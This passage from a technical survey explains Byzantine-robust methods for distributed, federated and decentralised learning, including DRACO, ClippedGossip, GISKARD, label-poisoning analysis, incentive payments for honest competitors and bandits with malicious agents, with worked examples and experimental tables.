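Protection against four liars therefore requires nine times the computation. Suppose there are 45 workers and 45 batches of examples. The server

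1. divides the workers into five groups of nine and gives each group nine batches,
2. asks every worker to compute the gradients for all nine batches of its group and send their sum,
3. takes the majority answer in each group,
4. adds the five majority answers.

The result is exactly the sum of all 45 gradients, even if all four liars are in one group. This version requires the number of workers to be a multiple of 2f + 1. A second version removes that restriction by arranging the batches in a circle and giving each worker 2f + 1 neighbouring ones. Each worker sends a weighted combination of its gradients, and the server uses a method from error-correcting codes to identify the false messages.

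DRACO produces the same model as training without adversarial workers, so any guarantee for ordinary training carries over without added assumptions about noise, convexity or the similarity of different batches. A rare example counts as much as any other, because the server doesn't judge gradients by how typical they are. The server also needs no record of workers' past behavior, so the adversarial workers can be different in each round.

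The extra computation may add less to the total time than the factor of 2f + 1 suggests. Chen and colleagues trained a large image classifier on 45 cloud machines. Five of them were Byzantine, so the method needed 11 copies of each gradient. The table shows the average time per round in seconds when the Byzantine machines sent a constant vector.

| Method | Computing gradients | Communication | Encoding and combining | Total |
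|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |
| DRACO, groups | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |

DRACO took only 2.3 times as long as plain averaging despite its extra computation, because communication took most of the time and each worker still sent only one vector. The slowdown would be larger on faster networks, where computation takes up more of the total time. DRACO was almost four times as fast as the geometric median, though a robust rule that needs less computation, or a faster approximation of the median, would narrow that gap.

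The number of copies needed of each computation depends on the number of adversarial workers, not just their share. Tolerating 10% adversarial workers takes 9 copies with 40 workers and 81 with 400. If just under half the workers may be adversarial, every worker has to process all the data, so there is no benefit from sharing the work.

Federated clients can't use DRACO without giving up their privacy, because several of them would need the same data. Repeating the work also catches only errors in the calculation. If the examples are false, honest workers will all return the same harmful gradient, and the majority vote will select it.

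### Accepting an approximate answer

Training usually tolerates small errors in the gradient, so a server might save work by not recovering it exactly. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) divide the data into M subsets and give each worker r of them, so that every two workers share the same number of subsets. Each honest worker divides the gradient for each of its subsets by the number of workers who hold that subset, so that subsets with more copies don't count extra, and combines the results into one vector. The server then applies a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean, to the vectors it receives.

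Like bucketing, this makes honest messages more alike before the robust rule combines them. But each worker averages before sending, so f adversarial workers produce only f false messages instead of corrupting whole buckets. If the operator assigns subsets at random, giving each worker two instead of one roughly halves the variance between honest messages but doubles the computation.

Li and colleagues prove that the error remaining after long training falls as each worker holds a larger share of the data, r/M. It reaches zero when everyone holds all of it. The remaining error, measured as a squared gradient averaged over the subsets, is approximately

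β² · c · (1 − r/M) / (1 − 2c · (1 − r/M))

Here β is an upper bound on how far any subset's gradient can be from the average, and c depends on the robust rule and the fraction of adversarial participants. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive.

Li and colleagues say that their method requires much less redundancy than exact recovery, but their theorem doesn't establish this. Suppose 4 of 20 workers are Byzantine and the method uses the trimmed mean, which has the lowest coefficient they list for this case (c is about 1.33). The denominator in their theorem is then positive only if each worker holds more than 62.5% of the data. This requires about 13 copies of each subset, while DRACO recovers the exact gradient with nine.

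The proof allows for the worst case, in which the differences between a worker's subsets never cancel. With random assignment they partly cancel, so two or three copies may help much more than the formula implies. In the paper's simulations, the method did better than existing ones. It can also be used with only two copies, whereas DRACO needs three to handle even one liar.

### Keeping several models when liars are the majority

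An attacker who can register many fake clients may outnumber the honest ones. A server without trusted data then cannot tell which model is right. For example, if 3 of 10 clients are honest, the other 7 could include two groups of three that each act like honest clients with different data. The server can still keep a model for each group and let the clients decide which one to use.

This idea, called list-decodable learning, comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, where a decoder that can't identify the original message may return a short list that contains it. *LiD-FL* (Liu, Shan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to federated learning. The server keeps a list of at least N/H models, rounded down, where N is the number of clients and H is the number of honest ones. It needs at least three models if 3 of 10 clients are honest, but only one if most are.

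In each round,

1. the server picks a model from the list and a client, both at random,
2. the client trains the model on its own data and returns an update,
3. the server applies the update and adds the result to the list as a new model,
4. every client receives all q + 1 models and votes for the one with the lowest loss on its own data,
5. the server drops the model with the fewest votes.

The vote protects one good model at a time. In the example there are four candidates, and the three honest clients vote for the best one. To get it dropped, the liars would have to give each of the other three models at least three votes, which takes nine votes, but they have only seven. If the list held only two models, the best model would have two rivals, and the liars could give three votes to each.

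Training is slow because the best model improves only when the server picks both that model and an honest client, which happens in one round out of ten in the example. Each update also comes from a single client, so there is no averaging to reduce the noise.

Liu and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses, the best model in the list approaches the lowest loss up to a remaining error proportional to

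q · (N/H) · (σ² + 4Lη)

where σ² is the variance of an honest gradient, L is the largest curvature of the loss and η is the error in the clients' measurements of the loss. In the example, q·N/H is 10, compared with 1 if all clients were honest and the server kept one model. The proof also requires enough clients to make it unlikely that inaccurate measurements split the honest vote.

Honest clients have to agree on which model is best, so the guarantee assumes that they have similar data. If the three honest clients preferred three different models, each model would get only one honest vote, and the liars could remove any of them. The server also has to know the minimum fraction of clients that are honest to choose the length of the list. Every client has to download q + 1 models per round, which is a heavy burden for phones.

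In experiments with image classifiers, including neural networks, the method withstood malicious majorities under various attacks. Lists longer than the minimum made training more stable, with about the same accuracy. In a preliminary test, performance improved when Liu and colleagues replaced the single random client with several robust aggregation rules, each of which produced a candidate update.

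At the end, each client tests the models in the list on its own data and uses the one it prefers. The client's data thus serves as the trusted data that the server lacks. However, a model with a backdoor can have a low loss on ordinary examples, so a client that checks only the loss could choose it.

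## Learning without a trusted server

All the methods so far rely on a server that every participant trusts. However, a server can fail, and whoever runs it decides what the group trains. In some networks, no participant can reach all the others, for example when sensors can only contact those nearby. In decentralised learning, there is no server, and each participant keeps its own copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours in the network.

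Removing the server lets a Byzantine participant equivocate, which means sending different models to different neighbours. Honest participants also receive models from different neighbours, so their own models can drift apart even when everyone is honest.

### Exact and approximate agreement

The Byzantine generals problem shows how equivocation can do harm. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they heard, and one of the three is a traitor. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second reports an order to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. A loyal lieutenant must obey a loyal commander, so the first has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the second lieutenant was told to retreat and must do so for the same reason, so the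 two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant now has three reports, one from the commander and one from each of the other two lieutenants, and follows the majority. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three reports are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three reports and reach the same decision. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that agreement with unsigned messages requires N > 3f. With signed messages, nobody can misreport what someone else said, and agreement is possible with any number of traitors.

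If everyone can contact everyone else, such protocols can replace the server. They give all honest participants identical copies of the N messages, and each participant then applies the same robust rule and gets the same result. But He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) note in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* that communication grows with the square of N when signatures are used. Every participant also has to know every other participant's identity, which is unrealistic in a network where most pairs have no direct link.

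Learning can often settle for approximate agreement, because training still works if honest models differ slightly. But one strict, classical version requires the honest participants to converge on a single vector that is a weighted average of their starting vectors. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, point out that repeated exchanges between participants can't achieve this with fewer than (d + 2)f + 1 participants, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of adversaries. With one adversary and a million parameters, that is 1,000,003 participants. They instead require only that communication bring the honest models closer, on average, to their initial average. This is enough for training, and the number of adversaries it can tolerate doesn't depend on d.

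### Gossip with clipping

In ordinary gossip, each participant replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models. If all participants are honest, repeating this step brings them to the same average. A single Byzantine neighbour can change the result to any value it chooses, just as it can when a server averages the models.

ClippedGossip, the method that He and colleagues proposed, limits how far each neighbour can move a participant's model. In each round a participant

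1. computes a gradient, updates its momentum and takes a training step,
2. sends the resulting model to its neighbours and receives theirs,
3. subtracts its own model from each neighbour's model,
4. shortens any difference longer than a radius τ to length τ,
5. adds the weighted differences to its own model.

The last three steps amount to

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that participant i gives to neighbour j. Suppose a participant's model is the single number 1.0 and it has four neighbours with weights of 0.2 each. Three honest neighbours send 0.8, 1.1 and 1.3, and a liar sends −16. With τ = 0.3, the differences are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.3 after clipping, and the new model is 0.98. Ordinary gossip would give −2.36. The method resembles centred clipping, except that each participant uses its own model as the reference point.

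The threat depends less on the number of Byzantine participants in the whole network than on the weight that honest participants give them. He et al. therefore measure it by δ, the largest total weight that any honest participant gives to Byzantine neighbours. One Byzantine participant with links to everyone can do more damage than many with few links. Participants can set the weight of a link to 1/(1 + the larger of the two neighbours' numbers of links). For an honest participant with four links, this weight is 0.2 if the neighbour has four or fewer. A Byzantine neighbour can lower the weight by claiming to have more links, but can't raise it above 0.2.

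For a suitable τ, He and colleagues prove that the squared gradient remaining after long training is at most proportional to

δ · G² / (spectral gap)²

The spectral gap measures how quickly ordinary gossip brings the honest participants to agreement. It is 1 if they are all linked to one another and 0 if some of them are connected to the rest only through Byzantine ones. The proof also requires δ to be small compared with the square of the gap, so a poorly connected network can tolerate very little Byzantine weight.

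### Bottlenecks in the network

He and colleagues use an example to show why poor connections are dangerous. Honest participants form two groups, A and B. Everyone is linked to everyone else in their own group, but only one link joins the two groups. One liar has a link to each group. Each participant holds a number, and the aim is to find the average.

Suppose everyone in A and B holds 0, and the liar pretends to be the link to another group like B whose members all hold 1. The correct average is 0. Now suppose everyone in B holds 1 while A still holds 0, and the liar pretends to be the link to a group whose members all hold 0. The correct average is 0.5. In both cases, group A appears to be connected to one group with zeros and another with ones, so it has to give the same answer, which will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of the two cases. With 50 participants in each group, the liar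 needs only 2 of the network's 2,453 links to do this.

A bottleneck can also reduce accuracy when everyone is honest. He and colleagues trained digit classifiers on such a network, with digits 0 to 4 in group A and 5 to 9 in group B. Under the geometric median and the trimmed mean, group A reached only about 50% accuracy. The one message it received from group B looked like an outlier, so these rules discarded it, along with all the information about the other five digits. ClippedGossip shortened the message but kept its direction, and did as well as ordinary gossip. The other rules improved when He and colleagues both added a second link between the groups and used bucketing.

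The two groups' models diverged even though their data was similar. In a test on CIFAR-10, averaging the models within one group gave over 80% accuracy under the geometric median and the trimmed mean, but averaging the models of both groups gave less than 30%. Each group had learned a good model, but the two models were too different to average.

### How many liars a network can tolerate

Gaucher and colleagues relate the number of tolerable liars to the algebraic connectivity, μ₂, of the honest part of the network. This number is an eigenvalue of a matrix that records who has links to whom. It is zero if the honest network is in separate pieces, and it grows as the network becomes harder to split. Let b be the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest participant has, with equal weights on all links. No method can guarantee an improvement on every network with a given μ₂ unless

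2b < μ₂

If every participant is linked to every other, μ₂ equals H and b equals f, so the condition becomes H > 2f, or N > 3f. Fewer than one third of the participants can then be adversarial, which is the same limit as for Byzantine agreement. With a trusted server, the limit is one half.

Adding honest neighbours does not always help. Suppose the honest participants form two groups of 13, and each participant is linked to the other 12 in its own group and to 8 in the other group. Then μ₂ is 16, so a guarantee requires fewer than 8 Byzantine neighbours per participant, even though each has 20 honest ones. Eight Byzantine neighbours could pose as members of a third group, and a participant couldn't tell which of the two outside groups was real.

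Gaucher and colleagues also propose a practical way to set the clipping radius. Each participant sorts the differences from its neighbours by length and uses the 2b-th longest length as τ. In the earlier example with one liar, this is the second longest, 0.3. They prove that the rule works whenever 4b < μ₂, which allows just under one fifth of participants to be Byzantine in a fully connected network. The guarantee for ClippedGossip is weaker and relies on a radius that a participant could calculate only if it knew which neighbours were honest. In their experiments, He and colleagues used a practical substitute that no theory supports.

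In a digit test on the network with two groups of 13, an attack that pushes the groups apart disrupted ClippedGossip, while the new rule still worked well. This evidence is limited because Gaucher and colleagues ran the training experiments with one random seed. The 2b limit is a worst case over all networks with the same μ₂, and some networks may tolerate more. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) emphasise in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* that the position of the liars in sparse networks matters as well as their number.

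Most robust decentralised methods leave a lasting error because liars keep some influence. In *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) try to remove this error by identifying the liars. Participants first train with an existing robust method. Each then computes two gradients from separate samples of its data and sends them to its neighbours, who look for senders whose gradients consistently differ from the rest. Participants then ignore the suspects and continue with ordinary decentralised training.

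Zhang and colleagues prove that the error then tends to zero as fast as it would without liars. But they assume that all honest participants draw their data from the same distribution, so others could end up ignoring honest participants with unusual data. The check also happens only once, so a liar that behaves well until the check is over would face no defence afterwards.

### Comparing updates without revealing them

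An attacker can also sometimes reconstruct private training examples from the model updates that neighbours exchange. Secure aggregation would hide these updates, but robust rules work by comparing them. Participants could instead add random noise to their updates before sending them, but the noise spreads out the honest updates and makes robust rules less accurate.

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids this conflict by finding the median of each parameter without revealing anyone's value. The protocol counts how many participants have a value of at most p, then raises or lowers p depending on whether the count reaches a majority. Suppose the honest values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, the allowed range is −2 to 2, and a fifth participant lies by always claiming that its value is at most p. For p = 0 the count is 1, so the median is above 0. For p = 1 the count is 4, so the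 median is at most 1. Each count halves the remaining range, and ten counts narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The liar can change each count by at most one.

Participants don't reveal their yes or no answers either. They use secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces so that a small group of holders learns nothing but a larger group can recover it. Holders can add their pieces together to get pieces of the sum. Giskard arranges small committees of participants in a tree, and for each question

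1. every participant splits its answer, 1 for yes or 0 for no, among the members of a committee at the bottom of the tree,
2. the committee checks that the hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by testing whether b(1 − b) is zero, and counts an invalid answer as 0,
3. each committee adds up its answers and passes the hidden total up the tree,
4. the top committee adds random noise to the final total, reveals it and chooses the next p.

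The noise protects individuals from anyone who sees the counts. The committee adds it after combining the answers, so it doesn't spread out the honest updates.

Giskard assumes that fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine. It also assumes that messages arrive within a known time, that participants can verify who sent them, and that the attacker chooses which participants to corrupt before the protocol starts. The last assumption matters because the same committees serve throughout training, so an attacker who could wait to see who was on the top committee could try to corrupt its members. The participants use Byzantine agreement only once, to agree on the random number that assigns them to committees.

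Giskard requires participants to transfer a very large amount of data. Touat and colleagues counted the messages in their implementation and used the counts to model large networks. With 10% Byzantine participants, the busiest participant would send and receive 392 GB in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 TB in a network of a million. These figures are for the median of a single parameter with ten questions, and the traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters. At one gigabit per second, transferring 1.99 TB takes over four hours. On these figures, Giskard could not train even a small neural network in a reasonable time, although Touat and colleagues present it as practical for large networks.

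Giskard puts less load on the busiest participant than having a single committee do all the work. In a network of a million participants, that load is 722 times smaller if 1% are Byzantine, but only about 14 times smaller if 20% are. Total communication across the network is slightly higher.

Touat and colleagues tested accuracy by running the median search without encryption or noise, with 25 of 100 participants Byzantine. The table shows the highest accuracy reached, in percent, under the attack from *Fall of Empires*. CAF is a newer robust rule that requires too much computation to run on secret shares.

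| Task and data | Giskard | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, moderately different data | 96 | 97 | 99 |
| Digits, very different data | 18 | 47 | 97 |
| CIFAR-10, similar data | 57 | 48 | 70 |
| CIFAR-10, moderately different data | 21 | 26 | 59 |

Giskard therefore has the usual weakness of the median when honest participants have different data. It did better than rules that need noise in every update. With 11,850 participants, 24% of them Byzantine, it had the highest accuracy in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. Under the *Fall of Empires* attack, it reached 63% accuracy at the weakest privacy level (ε = 100), compared with 16% for CAF and 10% for the median, both with noisy updates. That level is a very weak formal guarantee, since even ε = 10 allows one person's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000.

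### Scoring answers in a network of language models

Participants who aren't training a model together can also use robust aggregation to judge each other's work. In a decentralised inference network, people run language models on their own machines and earn rewards for answering requests. Cryptographic proof that a model ran correctly is too slow for interactive use, so some designs have other participants, called evaluators, score the answers. Evaluators can be unreliable or dishonest. For example, they might give high scores to a partner's poor answers.

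*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a network with five language models and five evaluators, small models that measure how similar two texts are. For each answer, the network picks three evaluators at random, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The network then combines the scores into one. The model's owner earns more for a high combined score and for a fast model. Evaluators earn more for being fast and for agreeing with the combined score.

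The researchers first compared ways of combining all five scores when nobody was dishonest. They used 2,000 answers to reading questions and news-summary tasks, and measured true quality by how many words an answer shared with a reference answer. The mean score had a correlation of 0.581 with this measure, the trimmed mean 0.725 and the median 0.748. The best single evaluator reached 0.754. The mean did worse because one faulty evaluator, with a correlation of −0.487, tended to score bad answers higher than good ones.

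They then made some evaluators dishonest. The table shows the percentage change in the average reward for answers when four of the five evaluators were dishonest. A smaller change means the attack had less effect.

| Attack | Mean | Trust-weighted mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.1 | −1.1 | −0.5 |
| Occasional large changes | −2.2 | −2.2 | −0.8 |
| Scores too low | −52.1 | −52.2 | −57.2 |
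| Scores too high | +39.3 | +39.4 | +44.9 |

The median did worse than the mean when the dishonest evaluators all pushed in the same direction, as expected from its breakdown point of one half, since at least two of any three evaluators were dishonest. The trimmed mean gave the same results as the median because dropping the highest and lowest of three scores leaves only the middle one. Even if three of five evaluators were honest, a random choice of three would include both dishonest evaluators 30% of the time.

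The trust-weighted mean was meant to weight evaluators by their records, but it barely differed from the plain mean. An evaluator gained trust whenever its score was within 5 points of the combined score, so most evaluators eventually reached the maximum. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that dishonest evaluators help determine the combined score used to judge them. They suggest occasionally including tasks with known answers. In the simulation, the evaluators scored every answer by comparing it with a reference answer, which a real network would not have for a new question.

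## Participants with limited powers or their own interests

Most of the guarantees so far protect against participants who can send anything and want to do as much harm as possible. But the robust rules that provide this protection also discard or shrink honest messages. Many real participants are less dangerous. A hospital may mislabel some of its scans but run the training program correctly, and a company that wants to mislead its competitors usually wants a good model for itself too.

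### Attackers who can only mislabel data

*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies workers who follow the procedure but have false labels on some of their examples. For instance, hackers with accounts on a university's email system might mark spam as legitimate to spoil its spam filter.

Attackers who can only falsify labels can't choose their gradients freely. In softmax regression, a simple classification method, an example's gradient is its features (such as pixel values) multiplied by the gaps between its label and the predicted probabilities. A false label changes only these gaps, which stay between −1 and 1.

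Let A be the largest distance between a mislabelling worker's gradient and the honest average, and let ζ be the largest such distance for an honest worker. The plain mean gives each of the N workers weight 1/N, so f mislabelling workers can move it by at most (f/N)·A. A robust rule's error depends instead on ζ. Peng and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee an error below f/(N − 2f) times ζ, or below ζ once a third of the workers are attackers. If 10% of workers mislabel, they can move the mean by at most 0.1A, while a robust rule can guarantee an error no smaller than 0.125ζ. At 40%, these limits are 0.4A and ζ. The mean therefore has the better guarantee unless A is clearly larger than ζ.

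Suppose six honest workers send 0 and three send 3, so the honest average is 1 and ζ is 2. The table shows the result the server computes when a tenth worker sends different false values. The trimmed mean drops the smallest and largest values.

| False value | A | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −1,000 | 1,001 | −99.1 | 0.75 | 0 |

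The mean is best in the first case, where the false value is no more unusual than the honest ones. The trimmed mean is slightly better in the second case, and the mean is useless in the third.

Over a whole training run, the mean leaves a squared gradient at most proportional to (f/N)²·A². Peng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee less than a constant times (f/N)²·min(A², ζ²) without knowing which workers are mislabelling. The mean is therefore optimal up to a constant factor when A is at most of order ζ, whatever fraction of workers mislabel. They show that softmax regression meets this condition when each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has and all workers' features are of similar size.

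They tested this with ten workers, one of which mislabelled its data. In one attack it changed each label b to 9 − b, and in the other it chose the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. When each worker held one class, the mean was the most accurate rule for softmax regression and a small neural network on handwritten digits, and for a larger network on CIFAR-10. Every rule was still less accurate than training without an attack, which is unsurprising because the mislabelling worker held all the training images of one class.

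In softmax regression, the mean did noticeably worse than the robust rules when workers had similar data. In further tests on the digits, the mean overtook the robust rules as the workers' data became less similar or the attacker flipped fewer labels. All these results come from a single attacker among ten workers, so they provide little evidence for or against the theory's claim about larger fractions of attackers.

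Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when honest data differ greatly or when the attackers' gradients are no more unusual than the honest ones. But an operator following this advice needs a good reason to believe that attackers can only change labels. Google's newer system gives such a reason because secure hardware computes the gradients.

### Errors on new examples

Restricting attackers to false data may also help a model perform well on new examples. The gap between a model's loss on new examples and its loss on the training data is called its generalisation error. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) bounds this error using how much the trained model's loss on any example can change if one honest training example is replaced.

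Without attackers, this change is proportional to 1/(Hm) for convex losses, where m is the number of examples each worker holds. Boudou and colleagues study a rule that considers every group of N − f gradients, measures each group's variance in the direction where it varies most, and averages the group with the smallest such variance. With this rule, f workers with poisoned data add a term of order f/(N − f). If at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, they can add a term of at least the order of √(f/(N − 2f)). Neither term shrinks as workers collect more data. With 20 workers, the two expressions are 0.54 and 1.08 when 7 are attackers, and 0.82 and 2.12 when 9 are.

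The difference arises because Byzantine workers can react to what they see. In the proof, half the honest workers push a parameter up and half push it down. The Byzantine workers push in the same direction as one half but at least twice as hard, which makes the rule drop the other half, and the model moves steadily in one direction. But if a particular honest example changes, the Byzantine workers see this in the messages and switch to extremely large values. The rule then discards those values and the model barely moves, so a single example determines whether the model moves steadily or hardly at all.

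Workers with poisoned data can't do this, because they fix their data before training starts and their gradients have to come from the loss function. A changed example can still make the rule swap up to f of the workers it averages, which accounts for the smaller term.

Earlier work found that Byzantine attacks and data poisoning do similar damage to a model's fit to its training data. This result is consistent with that finding, since fit depends on how accurate each step is, while generalisation here depends on how sensitive the whole run is to one example. However, the larger term comes from a contrived worst case, and the proof covers only one rule. Boudou and colleagues also simulated a one-parameter problem with 15 workers, in which the Byzantine attack did more harm than the worst data poisoning for every number of attackers from one to seven. When fewer than a third of workers are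 Byzantine, it is unknown whether the gap is more than a constant factor.

One proposal is to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that would let a worker show that its update follows from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A Byzantine worker could then attack only by poisoning its data. The server would still need a robust rule, since the proof cannot show that the data are true.

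### How many attackers a production system faces

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue in *Back to the Drawing Board* that research on federated learning has assumed far too many attackers. Studies of attacks often let the attacker control 20% or more of the clients. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. At their estimate of $25 per phone, buying that many would cost over $6 billion, not counting the work of breaking into them.

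They consider two threats realistic for systems with thousands of clients or more. An attacker who only feeds false data to the training program might reach 0.1% of clients. One who breaks into devices and sends false updates might reach 0.01%, which for the keyboard is 100,000 phones. These shares come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of real attacks. The researchers also assume the operator can keep out fake accounts. Two of the four worked at Google.

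The table shows the accuracy of plain averaging in percent under these assumptions. The second task is to classify shoppers by their purchases.

| Task | No attack | False labels, 0.1% of clients | False updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchases | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

For a third task, recognising handwritten characters, the paper gives conflicting figures. The loss from false updates is 10 points in its introduction and about 2 in its results.

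Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, because most rounds include no compromised client. This seems too strong for attacks that send false updates. They report the highest accuracy a model reached, and acknowledge that under plain averaging a single false update can stop further learning. If 0.01% of clients are compromised and the server picks 50 per round, the first false update arrives after about 200 rounds on average. With 5,000 clients per round, which they give as the upper end for production systems, it would arrive after two or three rounds on average.

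Their results for simple defences are more convincing. Norm-bounding shortens any update longer than a fixed threshold and then averages, which takes hardly more computation than plain averaging. At the assumed shares of attackers, norm-bounding, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean each lost at most one point of accuracy on all three tasks. In most settings the loss was below one point even with 1% of clients compromised. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, norm-bounding lost less than 5 points and the other two rules lost nothing.

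Limiting how many examples each client may use also worked well against false labels, because attackers did more damage with very large false datasets. The training program can enforce this limit, since an attacker who only supplies data has not tampered with the program.

Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore question whether production systems need more sophisticated rules that take more computation. Their evidence covers only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, not backdoors. It also applies best to very large systems, because in a group of 20 hospitals, one compromised member is already 5% of the total. For such groups, they argue instead that false updates are unlikely because members have contracts and professionally maintained software.

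Later researchers have accepted parts of this view. Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the plain mean, but object that the earlier study considered very few attackers and had no theory. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge the argument that research has overstated the danger, because many attacks require detailed knowledge of other clients' updates or of the server's rule. But they warn against assuming existing defences are secure, and their new attack lowered accuracy by a further 8–10% compared with earlier ones. The two positions are compatible, because a stronger attack shows what a capable attacker could do, but not how many clients the attacker could capture.

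### Competitors who also want a good model

Participants may also have reasons to lie that an operator can change. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, consider firms that benefit from a good model but also from their rivals having bad ones. In their simplest game, N players each hold some data and want to estimate an average. Player i's reward is

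(average squared error of the other players) − λ · (player i's own squared error)

where λ measures how much the player values its own accuracy compared with harming others. Each player sends an estimate to the server, which returns the mean of all of them. A player may add random noise or a bias to what it sends, and may combine the server's answer with its own data.

A player loses nothing by lying here, because it knows what noise it added and can subtract the effect from the server's answer. Adding noise of variance α² raises each rival's squared error by α²/N² if the rivals trust the answer fully. Rivals can protect themselves by relying more on their own data, but more noise still harms them more as long as they give the answer any weight. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no equilibrium in which all players limit their lies, so collaboration becomes useless.

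Their remedy is to charge each player C times the squared distance between its message and the mean of all messages, and to share the money equally among the other players. With ten players, noise of variance α² gains a player at most 0.01α² through its rivals' errors. It raises the player's own charge by 0.81C·α², and the player gets back 0.01C·α² because the noise also moves the mean away from everyone else's message. Lying therefore loses money if 0.8C is more than 0.01, or C > 0.0125. The general condition is

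C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1)

Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by lying if the others are honest. Honest players have an expected net payment of zero. With ten players, each prefers joining to working alone if λ is above about 0.12. The server does not need the true average or information about who lied.

If players can't exchange money, the server can instead add noise to the answer it returns to each player, adding more the further that player's message was from the mean. This works only if every player depends on the answer to some extent. A player that uses only its own data loses nothing from a noisy answer and can lie without limit. Dorner and colleagues missed this condition in earlier versions of their proof. They found the gap while using a language model to help formalise their results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

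They extend the payments to training with SGD, under the stronger assumptions that the loss is strongly convex and that players only add unbiased noise, in amounts they choose before training starts. In experiments with neural networks that classified handwritten characters and tweets, adding almost no noise was the best strategy once C was large enough. Replacing the mean with the median, without payments, did not have this effect, because players could add more noise and do as much damage as before.

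Payments also penalize honest participants with unusual data, because their messages are far from the mean. The theory assumes that all participants draw their data from a common source and can't predict whether they will be outliers. A hospital that knows its patients are unusual would expect to pay every time and might not join. Dorner and colleagues therefore recommend the scheme for firms rather than individuals, with C as low as possible. They also warn that a large enough group of colluding participants could shift the mean towards its own false messages and pay less.

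The scheme works only on participants who care about the payment. If a player values harm to its rivals k times as much as the reward formula assumes, C has to be k times as large, and the server doesn't know k. No value of C deters a saboteur willing to pay any charge or changes how a broken machine behaves. A noisy answer also doesn't deter an attacker who never intended to use the model. Setting C very high as a precaution would raise the charges on honest outliers in the same proportion.

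## Blocking agents whose recommendations turn out badly

Agents that choose among the same arms can defend themselves without payments by trying the arms others recommend and blocking agents whose recommendations turn out badly. Vial and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea (final version 2021). In their setting, H honest agents face the same K arms and occasionally ask another agent, chosen at random, which arm is best. The f malicious agents may recommend any arm.

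The agents exchange only the names of arms. This keeps messages short and prevents a dishonest agent from sending false reward data, which it could do in systems where agents pool their results, such as the one in *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025).

### Choosing arms by optimistic estimates

An honest agent needs a rule for choosing among arms whose average rewards it doesn't know. Vial and colleagues use a standard one, the upper confidence bound (UCB). Before each choice, the agent computes an index for every arm,

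index = average reward so far + √(α · ln t / n)

and chooses the arm with the highest index. Here t is the number of choices made so far, n is the number of times the agent has chosen this arm, and α is a constant, which was 4 in their experiments. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent learns about an arm and slowly grows while the agent ignores it.

Suppose a diner has spent 100 evenings at three restaurants.

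| Restaurant | Visits | Average | Bonus | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1.31 |
| B | 20 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| C | 10 | 0.5 | 1.36 | 1.86 |

The diner goes to C next, even though it has the worst average, because ten visits give little information about it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, traces the method to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985.

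The bonus also determines how much regret a bad arm can cause. With high probability, each arm's observed average is within one bonus of its true average. The index of a worse arm is then at most two bonuses above its true average, while the index of the best arm is at least its true average. The agent can therefore prefer the worse arm only while two bonuses are at least as large as the gap Δ, which means

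n ≤ 4α · ln T / Δ²

Each of these choices adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds at most about 4α · ln T / Δ over T choices. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the same threshold for a common version with α = 1.5, in which an agent must try an arm about 6 ln T/Δ² times before it can reliably tell that arm from the best one.

Arms that are almost as good as the best one add the most regret, because the agent needs many trials to rule them out. An agent working alone has to rule out all K − 1 worse arms, so its regret is of order K · log T/Δ.

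### Dividing up the arms

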